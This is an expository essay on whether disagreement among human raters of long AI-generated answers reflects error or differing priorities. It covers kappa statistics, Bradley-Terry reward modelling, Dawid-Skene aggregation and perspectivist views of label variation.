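# Whether raters who disagree about long answers are making errors or have different priorities

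## How agreement between raters of long answers is measured

Developers of language models rely on people to tell them which answers are good. A long answer is a reply of a paragraph or more to an open question that could have many good answers. To judge long answers, a rater usually reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second rater given the same pair often picks the other, whether the raters are experts or have no special knowledge of the subject.

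Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, gave an expert two answers to a Reddit question about why people go bald on the top of the head but keep the hair on the sides. Answer A, written by a language model, gave two causes: the follicles on top are more sensitive to a hormone, and the sides get less sun. Answer B, written by a Reddit user, warned that the matter is unsettled and then explained a single hypothesis, that the growing skull stretches a band of tissue across the top of the head. The expert chose A because it covered more causes.

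Suppose a second expert chooses B. One of them may have made an error. If sunlight has nothing to do with this kind of baldness, the expert who gave A credit for mentioning it would presumably change the verdict on learning this. Or both may see the same merits and faults but weigh them differently, one caring most about completeness and the other about admitting what nobody knows. Or neither may have had a settled preference. Forced to choose, each went with whatever stood out at the time and might choose differently next week.

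### The rating task and what it is for

Xu and colleagues used the typical task, in which raters choose the better of two answers, but made the rest of the process unusually thorough. They hired 13 experts in seven fields, who also said whether each choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph to justify it. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question. The choice is the rater's overall preference, taking everything about the two answers into account.

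Researchers word the question they ask raters differently. According to Xu and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues asked raters in 2021 which text "answered the question better / was more relevant to the question", while Nakano and colleagues asked that year how useful the answer would be to the person who posed the question. A relevant answer that its reader cannot follow might be rated well under the first wording and badly under the second.

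One of the two main uses of the verdicts is to compare systems by counting wins. In Xu and colleagues' study, the experts preferred the model's answer to a popular human one 61.8% of the time on average, ranging from 24.4% in history to 90% in economics and law.

The other use is to train a reward model. This is a neural network that, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Developers fit it to a large collection of human choices and then train a language model to write answers that score well. Since raters supply choices and no scores, something has to connect the two, and the usual connection is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

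P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on A's score minus B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's is 1 point higher, and 95% when A's is 3 points higher. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that choices between pairs can therefore reveal only differences in score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

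The formula has a score for each answer but no term for the rater. If seven raters in ten choose A, A's best-fitting lead over B, taking that pair alone, is about 0.85. The lead is the same whether seven raters firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, or all ten waver and each would choose A seven times out of ten. A textbook with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), says the formula assumes that observed preferences are "a noisy reflection" of each answer's underlying strength. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that two reasonable raters may disagree.

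### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict. For more than two raters, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe the most common method, which is to average this percentage over all pairs of raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead counts only the items on which everyone agrees. The two methods can give very different results. When five raters split four to one, six of the ten pairs of raters agree, so the item counts as 60% by the first method and zero by the second.

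Percentages also overstate how well raters agree, because some agreement happens by chance. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives an extreme example in which annotators search a text of 19,000 words and symbols for the roughly 200 that belong to a rare kind of passage. Two annotators who each mark 200, with none in common, still agree on 98% of the text.

Kappa is the standard correction:

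kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa calculate chance agreement differently. Cohen's, which is for two raters, multiplies the share of A verdicts from one rater by the share from the other, does the same for B, and adds the results. Fleiss's takes any number of raters, pools their verdicts, and treats everyone as if they chose A at the same overall rate. The two coefficients are close when raters choose A at similar rates. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classed 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agreed on 17. One called 30% of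 them abnormal and the other 45%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.68. The gap is wider when the raters' rates differ more. If one rater chooses A 80% of the time and the other 40%, and they agree on 60% of pairs, Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and Fleiss's is 0.17. Artstein calls the two coefficients incompatible and asks researchers to say which one they report.

### What lopsided labels do to kappa

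Two pairs of raters might each compare 200 pairs of answers, with the answers in each pair labeled A and B. In the first pair of raters, the even case, each rater chooses A half the time. In the second, the lopsided case, each rater chooses A 90% of the time, perhaps because A always comes from a much better system.

| | Even case | Lopsided case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose A | 65 | 165 |
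| Both choose B | 65 | 5 |
| They differ | 70 | 30 |
| Percentage agreement | 65% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Kappa is lower in the lopsided case, even though the raters agree 85% of the time, compared with 65% in the even case. Chance agreement in the even case is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. In the lopsided case, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

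In the lopsided case, each rater chose B 20 times, but they coincided on only five. They agree that A is generally better but have almost no shared view of when it is worse. For this reason, Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each label separately. Kappa reflects this disagreement about B, though some people call the effect a defect of kappa. In the scenarios in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect starts to show once one category makes up more than about 60% of the cases, well below the 90% in this example.

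Kappa for preferences also depends on the labels, which are partly the researcher's choice. Suppose the lopsided raters saw the answers on the left and right of the screen in random order, and their verdicts were recorded as "left" and "right" instead of "new system" and "old system". Each rater would then choose "left" about half the time, so chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to about 0.70, even though the verdicts were the same. A kappa for preferences therefore means little unless the reader knows what the labels stood for.

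Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) found the lopsided case with real annotators in *MARCH*. They asked graduate-level annotators yes-or-no questions about 60 of the ambiguous questions in a set they had built. Pairs of annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether the long answer contained the two short answers it was supposed to combine, but Fleiss's kappa was −0.006, slightly below chance. They agreed equally often on whether the rewritten questions cleared up the ambiguity, and kappa for that check was 0.851.

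The figures for the long answers are consistent with 179 "yes" votes and one "no", with three votes on each item. The paper describes five annotators, but five votes per item do not reproduce its numbers. The figures for the rewritten questions also fit one dissenting "no", plus two items that everyone marked "no". Those two items account for the whole difference between the agreement scores of −0.006 and 0.851.

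Park and colleagues are surely right to conclude that the low kappa reflects no genuine disagreement. But the votes are no evidence that the annotators would have recognised a bad long answer, since the sample held none that they agreed was bad. The arithmetic behind the low kappa also applies to preference ratings, but the case is otherwise a limited guide to preferences. These "long answers" are single sentences, the task was a yes-or-no check, and the paper's main text gives a kappa of 0.95 for what looks like the same check.

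### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

Papers tend to describe kappa values in words. Xu and colleagues call agreement fair among economists (Fleiss's kappa of 0.40), moderate among physicists (0.50) and biologists (0.52), and substantial among historians (0.65). Landis and Koch introduced these labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977) because they needed consistent terms for one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They labelled 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Even so, *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical imaging studies, found that most of them used the scale.

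Other conventions use different thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets the threshold for acceptable agreement at 0.6, and Artstein reports that computational linguists have mostly settled on 0.8 for reliable labels. The historians' 0.65 is therefore substantial, acceptable or not quite reliable, depending on the convention.

Vanbelle and colleagues advise against using the verbal labels at all, because how much agreement is enough depends on the consequences of the decision. Researchers also apply the scale to coefficients it wasn't designed for. The labels also leave out the uncertainty in the estimates. In their full example, with five obstetricians and 20 traces, Cohen-style kappa is 0.45 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67, a range that runs from "fair" to "substantial".

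The expert ratings of long answers come from equally small samples. The economics figure of 0.40 is based on two people and 20 questions. If they used both labels about equally often, they agreed on 14 of the 20, and one more match would have raised the figure to 0.50, which counts as "moderate".

### How much, and not why

A larger sample would fix the uncertainty but would not explain the disagreement. In the even case, the 65% agreement and kappa of 0.30 could arise in at least three ways. Two raters with identical priorities would agree this often if each independently misjudged 23% of the pairs. Two raters who never made a mistake would do so if one put completeness first, the other put concision first, and the two qualities favoured different answers in 35% of the pairs. Two raters who shared a real preference on only 60 of the 200 pairs, and in effect chose at random on the other 140,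 would also agree on about 130.

A closer look at the same verdicts can sometimes reveal a pattern that isn't visible in the overall agreement figure. One of Vanbelle and colleagues' five obstetricians called 60% of the traces abnormal, far more than most of the others did, and without that person average agreement rises from 73% to 88%. But the breakdown doesn't show whether that obstetrician was careless or more worried about missing a baby in distress. Telling these explanations apart takes other evidence, such as the raters' stated reasons, their response when someone points out a mistake, or their verdicts on the same pair a month later. Xu and colleagues write that disagreement between their experts "is not a failure" to evaluate properly, but the support for this has to come from the paragraphs the experts wrote, because kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 are compatible with both that view and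 its opposite.

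## The view that disagreement is error to be averaged out

When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, the simplest explanation is that some of them are wrong. On this view, one answer is better for nearly everyone who might ask the question, but raters often fail to pick it because the task is hard. If their mistakes go in different directions, a developer can cancel them out by collecting several ratings of each pair and averaging them.

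This view can be right even if raters have different tastes. Nobody who asks why people go bald on top, for example, wants an answer with an invented cause, a contradiction or an irrelevant paragraph. If faults like these decide most comparisons, differences over the ideal amount of detail will matter little.

### Why raters would get long answers wrong

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, interviewed the raters who had compared answers for their study. The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and covered subjects including history, politics and biology. Most of the raters were computer science graduate students. They could look things up on Wikipedia, but often didn't know enough about the topic to judge whether an answer was correct. They also struggled with the length of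 the answers, especially when part of an answer was right and the rest repeated or contradicted it. They spent about two minutes on each pair, a fraction of the time that Xu and colleagues' experts took to choose an answer and write down their reasons.

Some of this no longer applies, because the 2021 model tended to repeat itself and current models rarely do. But better writing doesn't make the rater an expert, and mistakes are probably harder to catch in fluent writing.

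The votes in the same study fit the error view fairly well. When raters compared one version of the model's answers with human answers from Reddit, 68% of the votes went to the human answer and 14% to the model's, with the rest ties. Krishna and colleagues also had raters compare two sets of answers from that model, one written with relevant Wikipedia passages available and the other with random passages. The split was 40% to 33%, with 27% ties. The votes were therefore more evenly divided when the gap in quality was small, as they would be if raters were making mistakes about a real difference. This is weak evidence, though, because the totals cover many questions and don't show how often two people disagreed about the same pair. Raters with different priorities would also tend to agree when one answer is much worse.

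### How a majority recovers the better answer

Suppose each rater picks the better answer 65% of the time, and that one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. With five raters, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.336 + 0.312 + 0.116 ≈ 0.76

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five raters are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. A majority of five mediocre raters is therefore right about 76% of the time, compared with 85% for 11 raters and 94% for 25. Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785.

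Two raters who are each right 65% of the time agree on only 54.5% of pairs, which is a kappa of about 0.09 if they use both labels equally often. Enough of these ratings combined still yield good labels, though most researchers would be tempted to throw them away. In the even case from the previous section, if error explains all of the disagreement, each rater is right 77% of the time and a majority of five is right about 92% of the time.

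Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, found something similar with real annotators, who had to choose which dictionary sense a word had in a given sentence. Trained annotators agreed poorly on some of the words. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected labels from up to 25 crowd workers for each sentence and combined them with a statistical model, which assigned most sentences a sense with high certainty, even for those words. But a word in a sentence is much more likely to have one right sense than a choice between two essays is to have one right answer, so the result supports the statistical method more than the view that disagreement about long answers is error.

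### Estimating error rates without known answers

A plain majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. With an answer key, a researcher could score the raters and trust the good ones more, but long answers rarely come with a key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had the same problem with medical records, in which several doctors may note down different things about a patient and nobody knows the true response. Their method works out the key and the scores together. For pairs of answers labelled A and B, it goes like this:

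1. Take the majority verdict on each pair as a provisional key.
2. Score each rater against the key. This gives two rates per rater: how often they vote A when the key says A, and how often they vote B when it says B. Also count how often the key says A overall.
3. Work out a new key. For each pair, start with the overall chance that A is right and multiply it by the chance that each rater would vote as they did if A were right. Do the same for B. Each result's share of the total is the new probability that A or B is right.
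4. Return to step 2 with the new key, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The key in the original method consists of probabilities, so a pair that is 70% likely to be A counts as 0.7 of an A when the raters are scored again. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) instead rounds each probability to a definite answer, which makes the method up to about eight times faster with similar accuracy.

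Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the method overrules the majority. Before anyone votes, A has a 20% chance of being right and B has an 80% chance. Two raters vote A and one votes B:

| | Vote | Chance of this vote if A is right | Chance of this vote if B is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 | A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rater 2 | A | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rater 3 | B | 0.10 | 0.80 |

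For A, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For B, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. A's share of the total is 11%, so B wins despite having one vote out of three. B's higher starting probability accounts for part of this, but B would win even from an equal start, with a probability of 66%. The third rater rarely votes B when A is right, so that vote is strong evidence for B.

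In the Dawid-Skene model, a rater who votes at random doesn't affect the estimate, because the vote is equally likely whichever answer is right. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, constructed a case in which most raters are spammers. In that case, majority voting never converges on the truth, no matter how much data is collected, while the Dawid-Skene estimate converges on it exponentially fast. Votes from raters who are reliably wrong are also useful, since the model can count them as evidence against the answers they chose. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters are reliably wrong, the model can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

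Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this method to the preferences that developers use to train language models. They allow a tie as a third verdict, drop the pairs whose most likely true verdict is a tie, and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. By their formula, an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. They report better results than with standard training methods. Their main assumption is that "A latent true preference exists." They add that this preference is a statistical summary of conflicting opinions and is not meant to force a single objectively correct answer, but under either interpretation the calculation rates people as more or less reliable by how well they match the summary.

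### Raters who follow one rule

If disagreement comes from poor preparation, well-prepared raters should agree more. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) prepared their raters thoroughly for *LFQA-E*, a test set of 7,649 comparisons between long answers to 1,625 questions. They made the comparisons hard on purpose by pairing exam answers with similar marks, Reddit answers with similar numbers of votes, and answers from models of similar strength. The ten raters had a relevant background or had taken relevant courses, and were given an expert-checked reference answer to each question. Before starting, each rater had to reach 90% consistency on 35 items that the researchers had labelled in advance.

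The raters also had a detailed procedure. They listed the key points in the reference and marked each point as accurate, inaccurate or missing in each of the two answers. Then they chose the answer that covered the key points better, or declared a tie. Factuality and completeness were the main criteria, and fluency hardly counted because nearly all the answers were fluent. Two raters judged each comparison independently, taking about seven minutes. Fan and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65.

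That equals the figure for historians in Xu and colleagues' study, which was the highest agreement among the fields quoted earlier. Fan and colleagues' pairs were also deliberately close. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and coefficients, and only one allowed ties. Fan and colleagues' design also can't separate the effects of the raters' training, the reference answers and the procedure.

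The remaining disagreement may be the better evidence for the error view. The procedure left raters little room to apply their own priorities, yet a kappa of 0.65 means they still disagreed on about 23% of the comparisons, if the three possible verdicts were equally common. Some of that may reflect judgement about which points in a reference are key, but much of it is presumably raters missing or misreading things in long texts.

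An obvious objection is that the procedure produced the agreement. One question asks how police track down a criminal during a manhunt. The reference lists relatives' homes, television news, licence plate scanners and social media. One answer mentions tracking dogs but gets no key point for them because they aren't in the reference. A reader might well find the dogs useful. Two raters who both ignore them will agree because they are following the same instruction. The 90% test also makes it harder for anyone who would insist on crediting the dogs to join the study.

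Defenders of the error view can reply that every measurement needs a shared rule. Two surveyors will get different heights for the same hill if one measures from sea level and the other from the valley floor, but that difference isn't a fact about the hill. If "better" means something different to each rater, the raters are answering different questions, and the researcher should have told them which one to answer.

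Whether this reply works depends on why a company hires raters. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) points out that a company may want raters to extend its own judgement to cases it has no time to decide. It can then test them against its own answers, overrule them when it disagrees, and treat their differences as noise. It may also hire them to provide evidence about facts, in which case a majority vote can be defensible for Condorcet's reason. But if the company wants to know what the public prefers, Coyne argues, it shouldn't necessarily expect much agreement, and measures of agreement are out of place.

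Fan and colleagues had already decided what made an answer better, so the reply holds in their case. Their kappa shows that trained raters can apply the rule fairly consistently, but not that people who read the answers for their own purposes would choose the same ones.

### Estimates of noise in preference datasets

Other researchers try to estimate how many labels in existing datasets are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give figures for five of them:

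| Dataset | Source of the labels | Estimated noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | 47.8% |

The 47.8% figure is hard to take literally. If that share of the labels were independent mistakes, two people labelling the same pair would agree 50.1% of the time, about as often as if they chose at random.

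The estimates come from a software tool called Cleanlab, which compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one. "Noise" here means a label that is surprising given the text. If most raters in a dataset like thorough answers and a few like short ones, the tool may flag many of the labels from those few, even if they would stand by every one. It uses only the text and the label, and an error and a minority preference can look identical in that data. Pan and colleagues don't try to separate the two. They list "subjective interpretation standards" alongside fatigue as a cause of inconsistent scores.

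The format of the data may explain the two high figures. Pan and colleagues work with single answers, each with its own label. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF include ratings of individual answers, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won. A good answer can lose to a better one, so a model that sees only the losing answer will often predict that it won. That would inflate the estimate even if no rater had made a mistake.

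Pan and colleagues propose training a reward model while ignoring labels that clash with those of similar answers. They set the share of ignored labels to match Cleanlab's estimate. To test the method, they flipped 20% of the labels in the three datasets with low estimates. On HelpSteer, the method cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. Every flipped label was an error by construction, so the result is good evidence that the method copes with errors, but no evidence that the labels it would discard from HH-RLHF or SHP are errors.

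Developers who have several verdicts on each item can drop the disputed items, as NVIDIA did in the original release of HelpSteer2. If all disagreement is error, this trades quantity for accuracy. Three raters who are each right 65% of the time will be unanimous on only 32% of pairs, but they will be right about 86% of those, compared with 72% for a majority vote on all the pairs. If the disagreement comes from different priorities, the trade is much worse. The disputed pairs are then mostly those where, say, one answer is more complete and the other more concise. Dropping them removes most of the information about how people choose between those qualities and makes the raters look more united than they were.

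### When raters don't share a target

This approach assumes that raters are all trying to reach the same correct judgment and that their errors are independent. Majority voting can't test the first assumption, because its arithmetic is the same whether each rater has a 60% chance of being right or 60% of the population prefers one answer.

Suppose that when one answer is more complete and the other is more concise, 60% of raters always choose the complete answer and 40% always choose the concise one. They all read carefully, and none would change their verdict on a second look. If a developer picks raters at random, the concise answer wins in 32% of panels of five, 15% of panels of 25, and about 2% of panels of 101. Adding raters removes the minority's view from the labels, just as it removed mistakes earlier.

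The Dawid-Skene method goes further and marks the minority down as unreliable. Imagine that the same five raters judge every pair, that three of them put completeness first and two put concision first, and that the two qualities favour different answers in 35% of the pairs. The majority always picks the more complete answer, so step 2 gives the three raters a perfect score and the other two a score of 65%. Those two get the same score as careless raters who misjudge 35% of the pairs, so step 3 gives their votes less weight.

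A majority vote can still be a fair way to settle a question with no right answer. Coyne notes that philosophers often defend majority rule as fair, particularly when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote may win another. But raters who prefer concise answers lose on the same issue every time.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The other assumption is that mistakes are independent. Sinha and colleagues justify it by saying that crowd workers usually don't know each other, work far apart and can't see each other's choices. This rules out copying, but people who have never met can still share a taste or a blind spot. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which annotators marking names tended to miss the same difficult ones.

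The conditions that make raters likely to misjudge long answers also make them likely to make the same mistakes. A rater who is tired, or who can't tell whether the content is correct, probably goes by something every rater can easily see, such as length, rather than choosing at random.

As an illustration, suppose the longer answer is better in half the pairs and worse in the other half. All raters have the same liking for length, so they pick the better answer 90% of the time when it is the longer one, and only 40% of the time when it is the shorter one. Each rater is right 65% of the time overall, as in the earlier calculation, but the majority behaves very differently:

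| Number of raters | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared liking for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 76% | 65% |
| 25 | 94% | 58% |

Going from five raters to 25 makes the labels worse. The majority of five is already right nearly every time the longer answer is better, so the main effect of adding raters is that the majority picks the longer answer more consistently when it is worse. Yet two of these raters agree on 67% of pairs, compared with 54.5% for raters whose mistakes are independent, so the raters whose majority vote is less accurate look more reliable. Passonneau and Carpenter make the same point with the extreme case of two annotators who agree perfectly because they are always wrong in a two-way choice.

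The Dawid-Skene method can correct a bias towards one of the labels, but the labels "A" and "B" are unrelated to length if the answers come in random order. Researchers could record the votes as "longer" and "shorter" instead, which would in principle let the method detect a bias towards longer answers. But they would first have to suspect length, and then repeat the exercise for a confident tone and anything else that might appeal to all raters. They would also have to decide whether preferring longer answers is a mistake. Some raters would withdraw their verdict if they noticed that padding had swayed them, while others may choose longer answers because they want the extra detail.

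## The view that raters validly weigh different qualities

Other researchers think raters often disagree about long answers because they care about different things, not because some are wrong. If so, collecting more ratings can show how common each preference is, but not which one is correct.

### Overall value as a weighted sum

A simple model makes this precise. Each answer has a score for each aspect, such as completeness. Each rater has a weight for each aspect, which is how much it counts for that rater. The rater multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results, and prefers the answer with the higher total:

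overall value = sum of (weight × aspect score)

In the following example, two raters agree on every score, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Completeness | Factuality | Concision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Answer B | 5 | 8 | 9 |

But they have different weights:

| | Completeness | Factuality | Concision | Value of A | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
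| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

For Rater 1, the value of A is 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.0. Rater 1 prefers A and Rater 2 prefers B, even though they would fill in the first table the same way.

Raters with much more similar priorities can disagree too. Suppose all raters give factuality a weight of 0.4 and split the other 0.6 between completeness and concision. They will prefer B if they give concision a weight above 0.24, and A if they give it less. A rater who gives it 0.2 will therefore choose A, and one who gives it 0.3 will choose B. Different weights can cause this disagreement only because each answer is better on some aspect. If A were better on every aspect, both raters would choose it whatever their weights.

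Both raters give factuality a large weight, but it doesn't affect either verdict because the answers are equally factual. If asked to explain their choices, the raters would probably mention completeness and concision. The qualities people mention therefore depend on how the two answers differ, as well as on what people care about.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater, but replacing each answer's score with its overall value to a particular rater adds one. Raters also make mistakes, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out a statistical framework that accounts for both these mistakes and differences between raters. One term represents what each annotator believes the right label is, and another represents how consistently the annotator expresses that belief.

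Researchers more commonly fit a single set of weights for everyone. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) did this with nine aspects, scored by language models and other software. Their model predicted 68% of human preferences between long answers, about as many as the language models they tested as judges. Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest positive weights. The weight for factuality was only 0.05, and the weight for relevance was −0.31.

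A fitted weight measures how well an aspect predicts people's choices, which can be quite different from how much they value it. So these weights probably don't mean that people hardly care about the truth and prefer less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may have scored well on relevance without appealing to readers. Also, about 70% of the preferences they used came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where voters may not have checked the facts.

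### What experts wrote about their choices

The best-known argument that experts have different priorities for long answers comes from Xu and colleagues, who asked their experts to explain every choice. They gave 35 candidates a paid trial and kept the 13 who qualified and wanted to continue. All 13 had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. There were three experts each in biology and history, two each in physics and economics, and one each in chemistry, law and technology.

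Each expert judged 20 pairs of answers, which gave 260 judgements on 140 pairs. In 75 pairs, one answer came from a popular Reddit post and the other from a 2022 version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The other 65 pairs consisted of two Reddit answers, one with more votes. The model's answers averaged 93 words. Current models write longer and generally more accurate answers, so the faults that decided these comparisons may be less common now.

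In the four fields with more than one expert, kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, and agreement was higher for pairs of Reddit answers than for pairs that included one of the model's answers. The paper's other figures imply that the experts within each field were unanimous on 57 of the 80 pairs in total, compared with about 30 if they had all chosen at random.

To find out why raters chose the answers they did, Xu and colleagues read 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 by crowd raters who had compared answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021 that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Each justification explained a choice between a human answer and a model answer. The researchers recorded which of nine aspects each justification mentioned and whether each of those aspects was decisive.

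The experts mentioned factuality in 36 justifications and the crowd raters in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for experts and six times for crowd raters. Crowd raters were much more likely to base their choice on concision or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally common in each.

The WebGPT raters agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. Xu and colleagues report that their experts agreed about 80% of the time. The two groups judged different pairs of answers, so the gap is weak evidence that expertise improves agreement.

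The paper's appendix gives examples of experts judging the same pair of answers. In one, two physicists compared explanations of how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. Answer A explains that the speaker produces a single wave that is the sum of all the others. Answer B compares this to ocean waves that collide and form a new pattern. One physicist chose A because ocean waves are transverse, meaning the water moves at right angles to the wave's direction, while sound waves are longitudinal. The other chose B because the comparison was visual and easy to understand.

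In another example, two economists compared answers to a question about what toll roads are for. Answer A describes a private road near the writer's house, where the tolls repay the builder and cover repairs and snow removal. Answer B says more generally that tolls pay for maintenance, construction or other state projects. The economists chose different answers, and the researchers list completeness as a reason for both choices.

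In a third example, two biologists chose the same answer about how sperm cells come to carry an X or a Y chromosome, but for different reasons. One thought that the answers gave almost identical information but that the chosen one had a clearer example. The other thought the chosen answer was more comprehensive. Raters can therefore prefer the same answer even when they have different priorities or see different merits in it.

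Xu and colleagues conclude that "computing an 'overall' score for answer quality is not meaningful", partly because good qualities such as completeness and concision can conflict. They recommend evaluating each aspect separately.

This conclusion is too strong. The experts were unanimous on 57 pairs, almost twice as many as chance would produce, so their overall preferences had a good deal in common. An average score is also meaningful in the weighted-sum model, where it is the value of the answer to someone with the average weights. But it may not match any rater's opinion. In the example with two raters, the average values are 7.1 for A and 7.2 for B, which is almost a tie, though neither rater thinks the answers are close.

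### From "crowd truth" to "human label variation"

Researchers saw disagreement as potentially informative before the current interest in long answers. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people to identify the relationship between two terms in a medical sentence. One sentence said that patients with kidney failure who received certain contrast agents showed signs of a skin and tissue disease. Some people said the agents caused the disease, while others called it a side effect. Aroyo and Welty considered both readings reasonable.

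The researchers concluded that "disagreement is not noise but signal" and proposed an approach called crowd truth. About 15 people label the relationship expressed in each sentence, and the researchers keep all the votes, not just the winning label. They calculate a sentence's clarity score by dividing the votes for the most popular relationship by the square root of the sum of the squared votes. If everyone chooses the same relationship, clarity is 1. If eight people choose one and six choose another, clarity is 8 / √(64 + 36) = 0.8. Unclear sentences count for less when the researchers train and test software.

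Aroyo and Welty also reject the idea that detailed guidelines improve labels. In their experience, guidelines remove disagreement by making people choose labels they may not believe in, an effect they call "perfuming the agreement scores". Fan and colleagues' raters were in a similar position because they couldn't credit an answer for mentioning tracking dogs.

Under crowd truth, some raters still count as bad. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, then label a worker low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. This penalizes raters with minority views less than the Dawid-Skene method does. Of the five raters in the earlier example, the two who always put concision first would pass because they agree with each other. But raters who share a bias would pass for the same reason.

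Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Her definition excludes errors, such as slips of attention, but she calls separating errors from informative variation an important open challenge.

Many researchers now take this approach. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works and trace "perspectivism", the view that language software should represent diverse human viewpoints, back to Aroyo and Welty. They distinguish systematic variation between annotators, which a model can learn, from random variation. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) go further and say the "ground truth" paradigm rests on a fallacy that treats disagreement as technical noise.

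Much of this work concerns ambiguous sentences or offensive comments, so it doesn't show why people disagree about long answers. Some of its claims are also stronger than the case for different priorities requires, such as Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Raters can validly differ about how much an error matters even if whether the answer contains one is a matter of fact.

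### Whether the written reasons reveal priorities

The justifications that Xu and colleagues coded are weaker evidence of different priorities than they appear. The 50 expert justifications were a random sample, not matched justifications from experts who disagreed. The totals from coding them show what experts tend to mention, but not whether two experts who disagreed about a pair of answers weighed qualities differently. The evidence for different weights is mainly the examples in the appendix, only two of which involve a disagreement.

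The toll road example doesn't fit the weighted-sum model very well. Both economists wanted a complete answer but disagreed about which answer was more complete, so they seem to differ in how they score completeness rather than how much weight they give it. A defender of the view could reply that completeness includes both depth and breadth. Answer A gives more depth about one road, while Answer B covers more uses of tolls, and one economist may value depth while the other values breadth.

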